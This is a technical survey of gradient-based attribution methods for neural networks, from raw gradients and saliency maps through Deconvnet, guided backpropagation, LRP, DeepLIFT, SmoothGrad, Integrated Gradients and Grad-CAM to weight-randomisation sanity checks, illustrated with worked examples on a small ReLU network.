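# Do attribution methods show what a neural network computes? Raw gradients and their modifications

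## What a gradient says about a network, and what "faithful" can mean

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. It gives each input feature (such as a pixel or a word) or each internal part of the network a score for how much it mattered to the output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. One use of these methods is to catch a model that gets the right answer from the wrong evidence. For example, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier that could rely on the highway in the background instead of the body of the car.

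The simplest attribution method computes the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input. Researchers began to draw gradients as saliency maps in the early 2010s, found them noisy, and have been altering them since. Some alterations make the maps cleaner, and others make the scores add up to the output. Critics object that the altered scores no longer describe the model that made the prediction. Other critics reply that the unaltered gradient also describes it wrongly. Both objections depend on what a gradient is and what an explanation must match to count as faithful.

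### From layers to gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off when its sum is negative. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

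Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the derivatives. It runs the network forwards, stores the intermediate values, and then works back from the output to the input, applying the chain rule at each layer. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write each derivative as a sum over the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so a path through an off unit adds nothing.

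A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, three hidden units and no biases:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = 4h1 − h2 + 5h3

For the input (2, 1), the three sums are 1, 3 and −1, so h1 = 1, h2 = 3, h3 is off, and y = 4 − 3 + 0 = 1. The gradient is calculated from the six paths between the inputs and the output. In each product below, the middle factor is the slope of the ReLU.

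| Path through | From x1 | From x2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 (on) | 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 | −1 × 1 × 4 = −4 |
| h2 (on) | 1 × 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 × 1 × −1 = −1 |
| h3 (off) | −1 × 0 × 5 = 0 | 1 × 0 × 5 = 0 |
| Gradient (sum) | 3 | −5 |

Several of the best-known modified methods change only that middle factor. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 increases y from 1 to 1.3, and raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 instead lowers y to 0.5, which matches the derivatives. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 6 and −5, which add up to 1, the value of y at the original inputs.

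The sum comes out this way because the ReLUs only pass or block their inputs. While h1 and h2 stay on and h3 stays off, the network reduces to y = 4(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = 3x1 − 5x2. This formula holds wherever x1 is greater than x2 and x1 + x2 is positive. On the other side of the line x1 = x2, at the input (1, 2) for instance, h1 is off, h3 is on, and the formula becomes y = −6x1 + 4x2. The lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2 divide the plane into four such regions, each with its own linear formula.

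Large ReLU networks work in the same way, with far more regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes such a network as a set of linear maps, where the input's region determines which map applies. The gradient of a given output is the weight vector of that map for that output. The gradient is undefined only on the borders between regions, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) points out that an input almost never lies on one, because the borders have a lower dimension than the input space. The same holds for networks with max-pooling or residual connections. So for almost every input, the gradient of a ReLU network is exactly the weight vector in use. If the network has biases, the linear formula also includes a constant, and the entries of gradient times input sum to the output minus that constant. In networks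 with smoother nonlinear functions, which include most language models, the gradient differs from the weights in use.

The choice of which output to differentiate also matters, and the logit is cleaner to explain than the softmax probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit, while Somani, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Propagating Transparency*, allow either. Suppose that y is the logit of one class and that the only rival class has a logit fixed at 0. The probability is then about 0.73 and its gradient is about (0.59, −0.98), which is a fifth of the logit's gradient. If y were 10, the factor would be below 0.0001 instead of a fifth, so the scores would nearly vanish just when the classifier was most confident. With several rivals, the gradient of the probability also mixes in the gradients of their logits.

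### Sensitivity, contribution and mechanism

Someone who asks why the small network returned 1 could be asking how the output would change if an input changed very slightly (sensitivity), how much of the output each input accounts for (contribution), or which internal steps produced the output (mechanism).

The gradient is, by definition, the sensitivity of a model's output to each input, but it doesn't show how much each input contributed to that output, even for a model as simple as a weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a forecast of capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000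 (the paper misprints this last figure as 1,000). Both rankings are correct. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the ranking by gradient, while an accountant explaining the total needs the ranking by contribution.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes sensitivity from contribution by their units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. Its example is Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2). When both inputs are zero, the derivative is 1 with respect to X1 and 0 with respect to X2, so the output is sensitive only to X1. But the X2 term contributes all of the output, because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1.

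In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the plain gradient gave every variable with a linear effect a score of about one, whatever the variable's value. The paper concludes that gradients are unsuitable for explaining individual effects. That is fair if the goal is to measure contribution, but the scores were correct as derivatives, since a straight line has a constant slope.

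*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of score using a small ReLU network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos. The paper derives reference sensitivities and contributions from the equations themselves. It concludes that the families of method measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation. It also finds that the network's scores could depart most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. Such a departure doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong about the network, which is all an attribution method describes, because a gradient can be exactly right about a network that is wrong about the physics.

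Contribution is harder to define than sensitivity because asking how much of the output is due to an input presupposes an alternative in which that input is absent. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a linear model, three common axioms force the scores to equal gradient times input. One of these is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output for a reference input. For a smooth model, the result allows a remainder that grows with the model's curvature. In the small network, gradient times input gives x1 a score of +6. But setting x1 to zero changes the input to (0, 1), which turns h1 off and h3 on and raises y from 1 to 4, so x1's contribution by removal is −3. Removing x2 raises y to 6, which agrees with its score of −5. Both measures are correct, but they disagree on x1 because changing it from 2 to 0 crosses the line where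 the network changes formula. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which should be reported with the scores.

Mechanism is a different matter again. Consider a second network:

y = 9·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 5(x1 − x2)

Because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, this network returns the same output as the first for every input. The two networks therefore also have the same gradient at every input, the same gradient times input, and the same change in output when any feature is removed. Yet for the input (2, 1), the first network computes its output of 1 as 4 − 3 + 0, and the second as 9 − 3 − 5. The second has no unit h3, and its last term comes from a direct connection that bypasses the hidden units. Any score that depends only on how outputs vary with inputs is the same for both networks, so distinguishing them requires examining their internal computations.

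### Output faithfulness and internal faithfulness

Whether missing that difference is a fault depends on what an explanation is supposed to match. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst outcome for a judge reading an explanation of a reoffending score. They argue that human opinion therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. By this standard, neither the noise in a raw gradient map nor the crisp outline of the dog in a modified one is evidence of how faithful the map is.

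Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of a network's reasoning process in the literature, only working assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. On that assumption, the two small networks reason identically, and a method that scored them differently would be unfaithful. Attribution researchers have a closely related axiom, implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for models that compute the same function. The raw gradient satisfies it. But the assumption is far too permissive for anyone who wants to know whether a network added 4, −3 and 0 or 9, −3 and −5, because it ignores how a network computes its output.

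Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, distinguish output faithfulness from internal faithfulness. *Output faithfulness* is the degree to which changing the highly scored features changes the model's output in line with the scores. The usual tests are deletion, which gradually replaces the top-ranked pixels with a neutral value, and insertion, which starts from a neutral image and gradually restores those pixels. *Internal faithfulness* is the degree to which the scores reflect the intermediate steps that produced the original prediction. They regard output faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful attribution, because the model can reach the same prediction on an altered image through hidden features that played no part in the original prediction.

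The small network shows how a removal test can mislead in this way. Setting x1 to zero gives an output of 4, the sum of −1 from h2 and +5 from h3. The test correctly measures the effect of removing x1, but that effect depends on h3, which was off and contributed nothing when the network produced the output being explained.

Internal faithfulness is the stricter and vaguer standard. Zhang and McMillan define the computational pathway as the sequence of intermediate representations and feature detectors that support the prediction, but this leaves open whether those are single units, whole channels or something larger. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still assess faithfulness through different proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model, and calls this an open validation problem.

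Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, rather than as pass or fail. They observe that an explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Their advice is sensible here because both sides of the dispute argue largely by counterexample.

### What "post-hoc" and "gradient-only" cover

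Critics of modified gradients often object to "post-hoc" methods. Higgs and colleagues use the word in its usual meaning, which is any method applied to a model after training, as opposed to reading the model's behaviour from a transparent structure such as a linear regression. The raw gradient is also post-hoc in this sense, because one computes it after training the network and fixing its weights. The dispute is therefore about what people do to the gradient, not when they compute it. A *post-hoc modification* is a change to the gradient, or to the model it comes from, made while explaining a trained model. Claims that a model is interpretable by design also need proof. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers by which a language model mixes information between words, as interpretable by nature, but Jacovi and Goldberg cite several later papers that cast doubt on this.

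The term "gradient-only" is just as ambiguous. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses it for methods that show whether changing a pixel would change the prediction, in contrast to methods that compare the image with a reference image. His examples are the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and Somani and colleagues repeat the pairing. But Grad-CAM computes the gradient only back to a late layer, averages it over each of that layer's feature maps, weights the maps by those averages and discards the negative results. In what follows, a *gradient-only explanation* uses only the raw gradient, with no altered backward rule, averaging or reference input, which excludes Grad-CAM. Gradient times input is a borderline case because it leaves the gradient unchanged but implicitly measures each input against zero.

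### The two claims in dispute

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that modified gradient methods describe a different model from the one being explained. According to the paper, ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradients noisy. Methods such as Grad-CAM smooth away the noise by producing a surrogate, a different function whose gradient the method in effect reports, and this makes the explanation less faithful. If this is right, a clean map may accurately describe the surrogate rather than the network that was trained.

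The other claim is that the raw gradient does not describe the model's reasoning either. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that the gradient gives the true rate of change of the output with respect to each pixel, but warn against mistaking this for a true list of the causes of a prediction. They find it "oddly artificial" to ask why the network gave this output and not the output for an infinitesimally different image, which is the question a gradient answers. The gradient also treats pixels one at a time, although a prediction may depend on combinations of pixels.

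The claims are compatible, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Even if a modified rule describes a surrogate, the unmodified gradient of the small network is still (3, −5), and we cannot tell from those two numbers whether the network has a unit h3.

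## 2013–2017: How the gradient came to be modified

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, which scores a class by a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class. For a deep network they used the gradient, which gives the weights of a linear approximation to the network near a given image. The pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object.

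To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, kept the largest value across the three colour channels. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so for the small network at (2, 1), it would turn (3, −5) into (3, 5), which no longer shows that raising x2 lowers the output. For the maps they published, they also averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image. So even these early saliency maps did not strictly show the raw gradient.

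They then used the maps to locate objects, with a network trained on 1.2 million images labelled only by class. A segmentation algorithm used the colours of the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and those of the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, then outlined the object. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. That was better than the 50.0% of their 2012 entry, which was trained on object positions, but well behind the winner's 29.9%. The gradient clearly carries information about where the object is, although the segmentation step also contributed to the result.

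### Noise and flat regions

Two complaints about these maps led to most of the later methods. One was that the maps look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes maps that highlight scattered pixels, apparently at random, and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. The paper leaves open whether these pixels are central to the network's decision, in which case the map is right despite looking noisy, or the raw gradient is a poor measure of importance.

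They also proposed a third explanation, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they added random noise to an image, too faint to see, then moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. One would expect this if the path crossed many borders between a ReLU network's linear regions. The gradient at one image can therefore be a poor guide to the gradient at an image that looks identical, though this doesn't show that either gradient is wrong.

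The other complaint was that the gradient vanishes wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off, the output is 1, and both the gradient and gradient times input are 0. The gradient is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change to x does not change the output. But only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1, and both methods attribute none of the increase to it. This problem is called saturation.

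Removing one input at a time does not always reveal which inputs matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a two-input network that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep the ReLU at 0. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are removed.

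Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) raised a more basic objection in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to explain what contributed to a classifier's score being above or below zero, the point where the classifier is most uncertain. They argued that the derivative at an input, which measures the score's sensitivity to small changes, has no direct relation to the score at that input and need not point towards the nearest place where the score is zero.

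### Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), published a month before Simonyan and colleagues' paper, introduced the earliest altered backward rule. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what patterns excite the feature maps inside an image classifier, not to answer either complaint. Their method, Deconvnet, starts from one activation in a layer, sets the others in that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by reversing each operation. Where the network took the maximum over a patch (max-pooling), Deconvnet returns the signal to the position that held the maximum. It then applies a ReLU to the signal and passes it through the layer's filters in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus added the ReLU because the feature maps of the original network are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

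Zeiler and Fergus used the method to improve a leading classifier. The pictures showed gaps and artefacts in its first two layers, and giving it smaller filters spaced more closely together made it more accurate.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that Deconvnet is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal at units that were off in the forward pass, whereas Deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, whether or not the unit was on. Sundararajan and colleagues instead say that Deconvnet sends signal only through units that are on. Shrikumar and colleagues agree with Simonyan's account, as do Springenberg and colleagues, who introduced the next method, guided backpropagation.

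In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier without max-pooling, and Deconvnet failed to produce recognisable images from the classifier's higher layers. Their solution, guided backpropagation, applies both tests, passing a signal back through a unit only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. They removed negative signals because these belong to units that lower the activation they were trying to visualise. This made the pictures much sharper. They also stated that neither Deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

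In the small network, the signals arriving at h1, h2 and h3 from the output are the output weights 4, −1 and 5. The three rules differ only in which of these signals they pass back for the input (2, 1).

| Rule | Signal passes if | h1 (on) | h2 (on) | h3 (off) | Scores for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | the unit was on | 4 | −1 | 0 | (3, −5) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | 4 | 0 | 5 | (−1, 1) |
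| Guided backpropagation | both | 4 | 0 | 0 | (4, −4) |

Deconvnet gives the wrong sign for the output's sensitivity to each input. It drops h2, which contributed −3 to the output, and sends a signal of 5 through h3, which contributed nothing. Because h3 computes the opposite difference to h1, its 5 outweighs the 4 from h1 and reverses the signs of the scores. Guided backpropagation avoids the error with h3 but still drops h2, so it gives the gradient of 4h1 alone. This is a reasonable picture of what pushes the output up, but it does not account for the output, because increasing either input also lowers y through h2.

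Neither rule solves saturation. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the signal that reaches the hidden unit is −1, so both rules block it.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the network's output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back from layer to layer, keeping the total constant. Unlike the linear approximation they first considered, LRP needs no second input. That approximation is made around a nearby input with a score of zero, but the nearest such input can look identical to the original image, which makes the explanation uninformative.

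The conservation requirement doesn't determine the scores, since there are many ways to divide a fixed total. The basic version, usually written LRP-z, divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum. If unit i has activation a_i and connects to unit j with weight w_ij, and if z_j is the whole sum at j, then

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j)·R_j

In the small network, the output of 1 is 4 − 3 + 0, so h1 receives a relevance of 4, h2 receives −3 and h3 receives 0. The sum at h1 is 2 − 1, so x1 receives 2/1 of h1's relevance, which is 8, and x2 receives −1/1 of it, which is −4. The sum at h2 is 2 + 1, so x1 receives two-thirds of h2's relevance, which is −2, and x2 receives one-third, which is −1. The totals are 6 for x1 and −5 for x2.

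These are the same scores as gradient times input, and not by accident. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, cite three earlier proofs that the two methods agree for networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The argument without pooling is short. Let g_j be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation a_j. At the output, relevance equals activation times derivative, because the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1. Suppose that the same holds for every unit in some layer, so that R_j = a_j·g_j. For the layer below, the rule becomes

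R_i = a_i·Σ_j w_ij·(a_j / z_j)·g_j

For a ReLU, a_j / z_j equals the unit's slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The sum is then the chain rule's formula for g_i, so R_i = a_i·g_i, and the same step applies at each layer down to the inputs.

The agreement fails for smooth activation functions, because the activation divided by the sum is not the slope. For tanh at a sum of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07. The agreement still holds with biases as long as z_j includes them, but the biases then absorb some of the relevance, so the scores no longer add up to the output. Bach and colleagues allow the user to redistribute the absorbed relevance among the inputs, which restores the total but breaks the match with gradient times input.

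LRP-z does not always solve the saturation problem. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the hidden activation is 0, so LRP-z attributes the entire output to the bias and gives both the hidden unit and x a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues and Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless list LRP among the methods that address saturation.

Bach and colleagues worried that dividing by a sum close to zero could make the relevances arbitrarily large. One remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, though this loses some relevance at each step. Another is to treat positive and negative contributions separately, with adjustable weights for each. Giving all the weight to the positive contributions produces the z+ rule, which several related methods also use. Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance only among the inputs that increased its sum, in proportion to how much they increased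 it. Sixt and colleagues describe the intention as tracing the positive evidence for the prediction.

For the small network, LRP-z+ gives (1, 0). At the output, h1 is the only unit with a positive contribution, so it receives the full relevance of 1. At h1, x1 added 2 and x2 subtracted 1, so x1 receives all of that relevance. The scores still sum to the output, but the z+ rule has discarded negative evidence at two successive layers, so x2 scores 0 even though removing it would raise y from 1 to 6. Unlike LRP-z, LRP-z+ is not a simple rescaling of the gradient, so Sixt and colleagues count only LRP-z as a gradient-based method. They tested the other rules in the next stage of the dispute.

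### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, works like backpropagation but replaces each slope with a ratio of finite changes. The user picks a neutral reference input, such as an all-black image for handwritten digits. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the actual input and the reference, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. At a ReLU, its Rescale rule divides the change in the unit's activation by the change in its summed input. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios along the paths through the network, as the chain rule does with slopes. Each input's score is the resulting multiplier times the change in that input.

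With a reference of x = 0, this resolves the saturation example. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the activation falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the two changes is 1/2, whereas the slope was 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and the attribution to x is 1/2 × 2 = 1, the full change in output.

Shrikumar and colleagues also avoided the gradient because it can make scores jump suddenly. For example, a single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0 at x = 9.9, and gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives x a score of 0.1. If the scores are meant to account for the output, DeepLIFT's score is more useful.

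On the small network with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (6, −5), the same as gradient times input. The network has no biases, so every unit's sum is 0 at the reference, and each ratio of changes is the unit's activation divided by its sum. The two methods differ only when some unit has a non-zero sum at the reference or the nonlinear function is not a ReLU.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies.

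### True gradients at other inputs

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients keep the ordinary backward rule and average the gradients it gives at inputs other than the one being explained.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad to reduce the noise in gradient maps. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each of n copies of the image, computes the gradient for each copy and takes the mean. They reasoned that if derivatives fluctuate meaninglessly over small changes in the input, a local average should be more informative than any single value. On an ImageNet classifier, they got the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but often failed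 on images with a plain background.

All of these judgements were made by eye because, as the paper acknowledges, there was no ground truth to measure against. They establish that SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, but not whether the noise it discards is part of how the network works.

For the small network at (2, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each input gives SmoothGrad scores of about (0.86, −2.83). The noise moves about 24% of the copies across the line x1 = x2, where the network changes formula. Unit h3 is on in those copies and h1 in the other 76%, while h2 is on in about 98% of all copies. Including gradients from the other side of the line in the average lowers the score of x1 in particular. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no copies would cross the line and the scores would be (3, −5), so the noise level determines how much the neighbouring region affects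 the explanation. Later criticism starts from the fact that SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of a blurred version of the function.

Averaging also slightly reduces the effect of saturation. In the example at x = 2, about 16% of copies with unit noise fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives x a score of about 0.16.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses saturation directly. It draws a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature moved:

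IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line)

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average derivative, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1.

The scores always satisfy completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the slopes along a path add up to the total change. It also guarantees that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted this guarantee as an axiom, which the raw gradient violates. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives the sign and size of a score a definite meaning. In practice, a computer approximates the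 average gradient along the path from 20 to 300 gradients, and the user can check that the scores add up to roughly the difference between the two outputs.

From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the small network scores of (6, −5). Since the network has no biases, scaling an input up or down never switches a unit on or off. The whole line from the baseline to the input therefore lies in one linear region, where the gradient is (3, −5), so the method gives the same scores as gradient times input.

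Other baselines give very different scores. One is (2, 3), where the output is also 0. On the line from there to (2, 1), x1 doesn't change, so its score is 0. The derivative with respect to x2 is 4 over the first half of the line and −5 over the second, which averages −0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x2, which is −2, gives x2 a score of 1. The scores (0, 1) satisfy completeness, as do (6, −5) and the (1, 0) from LRP-z+. Completeness therefore rules out some bad explanations but is far from sufficient to identify a good one.

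Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros, so they would not recommend (2, 3). But a black baseline can hide relevant features. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if a method multiplies by pixel values and black is coded as 0, it will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Sundararajan and colleagues justify their choice of a straight line by proving that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

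These axioms leave room for disagreement about what the scores should be. For example, when a function returns the smaller of two positive inputs, min(x1, x2), and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading because both inputs are relevant to a minimum, so they devised a second rule, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the same result with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which features could be added. It splits the credit equally in this case, and they considered the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. They are probably right, because the function alone doesn't determine how to share credit for an effect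 that needs both inputs.

The scores still helped to find a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to atoms of one molecule that were bonded to different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to discover that the architecture failed to combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level, identifying which region of an image supports a given class. An earlier method, class activation mapping, did this only for networks that average each final feature map to a single number before classifying. Grad-CAM extends it to other convolutional networks by weighting each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient. It then combines the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

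Grad-CAM therefore uses true derivatives at the original input, but only for the layers above that late layer. The lower layers affect the map through the activations they produce. Grad-CAM doesn't trace those activations back to pixels, so it assumes that each position in the feature map corresponds to the same position in the image.

The small network has no feature maps, so we can show the effect of averaging with a layer that has two maps and two positions, left and right. Suppose map A has activations (2, 0) and derivatives (3, 1), while map B has activations (0, 1) and derivatives (4, 0). The derivatives average 2 in each map, so Grad-CAM scores the left position 2 × 2 = 4 and the right position 2 × 1 = 2. If we instead multiply each activation by its own derivative, the scores are 6 and 0. Grad-CAM therefore highlights the right position even though the only active unit there has a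 derivative of zero. In networks that suit the older method, the derivatives are equal across each map, so averaging doesn't change the scores.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so the Grad-CAM paper also multiplies them by guided backpropagation's scores to recover fine detail. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the combination inherits guided backpropagation's loss of negative signals.

### The same function in another network

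Only some of these methods give the same scores for the two equivalent small networks. The second network is y = 9·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 5(x1 − x2). The table compares the two networks' scores at (x1, x2) = (2, 1).

| Method | How it departs from the raw gradient | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | no change | (3, −5) | (3, −5) |
| Deconvnet | changes the backward rule | (−1, 1) | (4, −4) |
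| Guided backpropagation | changes the backward rule | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| LRP-z | changes the backward rule, but equals gradient times input here | (6, −5) | (6, −5) |
| LRP-z+ | changes the backward rule | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale, from zero) | changes the backward rule | (6, −5) | (6, −5) |
| SmoothGrad (unit noise) | averages true gradients at noisy inputs | (0.86, −2.83) | (0.86, −2.83) |
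| Integrated Gradients (from zero) | averages true gradients along a line | (6, −5) | (6, −5) |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients must give the same attributions for both networks, since they use only gradients of the overall function. Methods with altered backward rules do so only in some cases. LRP-z and DeepLIFT agree here because neither network has biases. Sundararajan and colleagues give two equivalent networks with biases that receive different attributions, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). At (3, 1) with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. They report a similar discrepancy for LRP, which arises when it redistributes the bias's share among the inputs.

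They regard this as a defect because training could produce either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and they see no reason for the explanation to depend on which. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gives the same rationale: if equivalent networks got different scores, the scores could carry information about the architecture. The raw gradient lacks that information, which anyone interested in mechanism would want. LRP-z+ picks up a real difference between the two small networks, because the second has a direct connection through which x2 adds 5 to the output. But a score can vary with the architecture and still misrepresent the computation. Deconvnet also distinguishes the two networks, but it does so by sending signal through h3, a unit that was off when the first network produced its output.

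## 2018–2020: Modified backward rules that ignore part of the model

By 2017, researchers had several ways of altering the gradient, but they still judged the results mostly by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how unreliable this is by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in a picture without a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar for some methods, so someone who sees a crisp outline of a bird can't tell whether it reflects the classifier or only the photograph.

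### Randomising the weights

Their main test computes a map for a trained network, replaces some of the learned weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended much on those weights. The cascading version randomises the layers one by one, from last to first, until the whole network is random. Another version randomises only one layer. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a large network can memorise without learning anything that helps on new images, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

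Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two images look, and identical images score 1.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's. Even when a network had learned shuffled labels, guided backpropagation gave positive scores to most of the digit.

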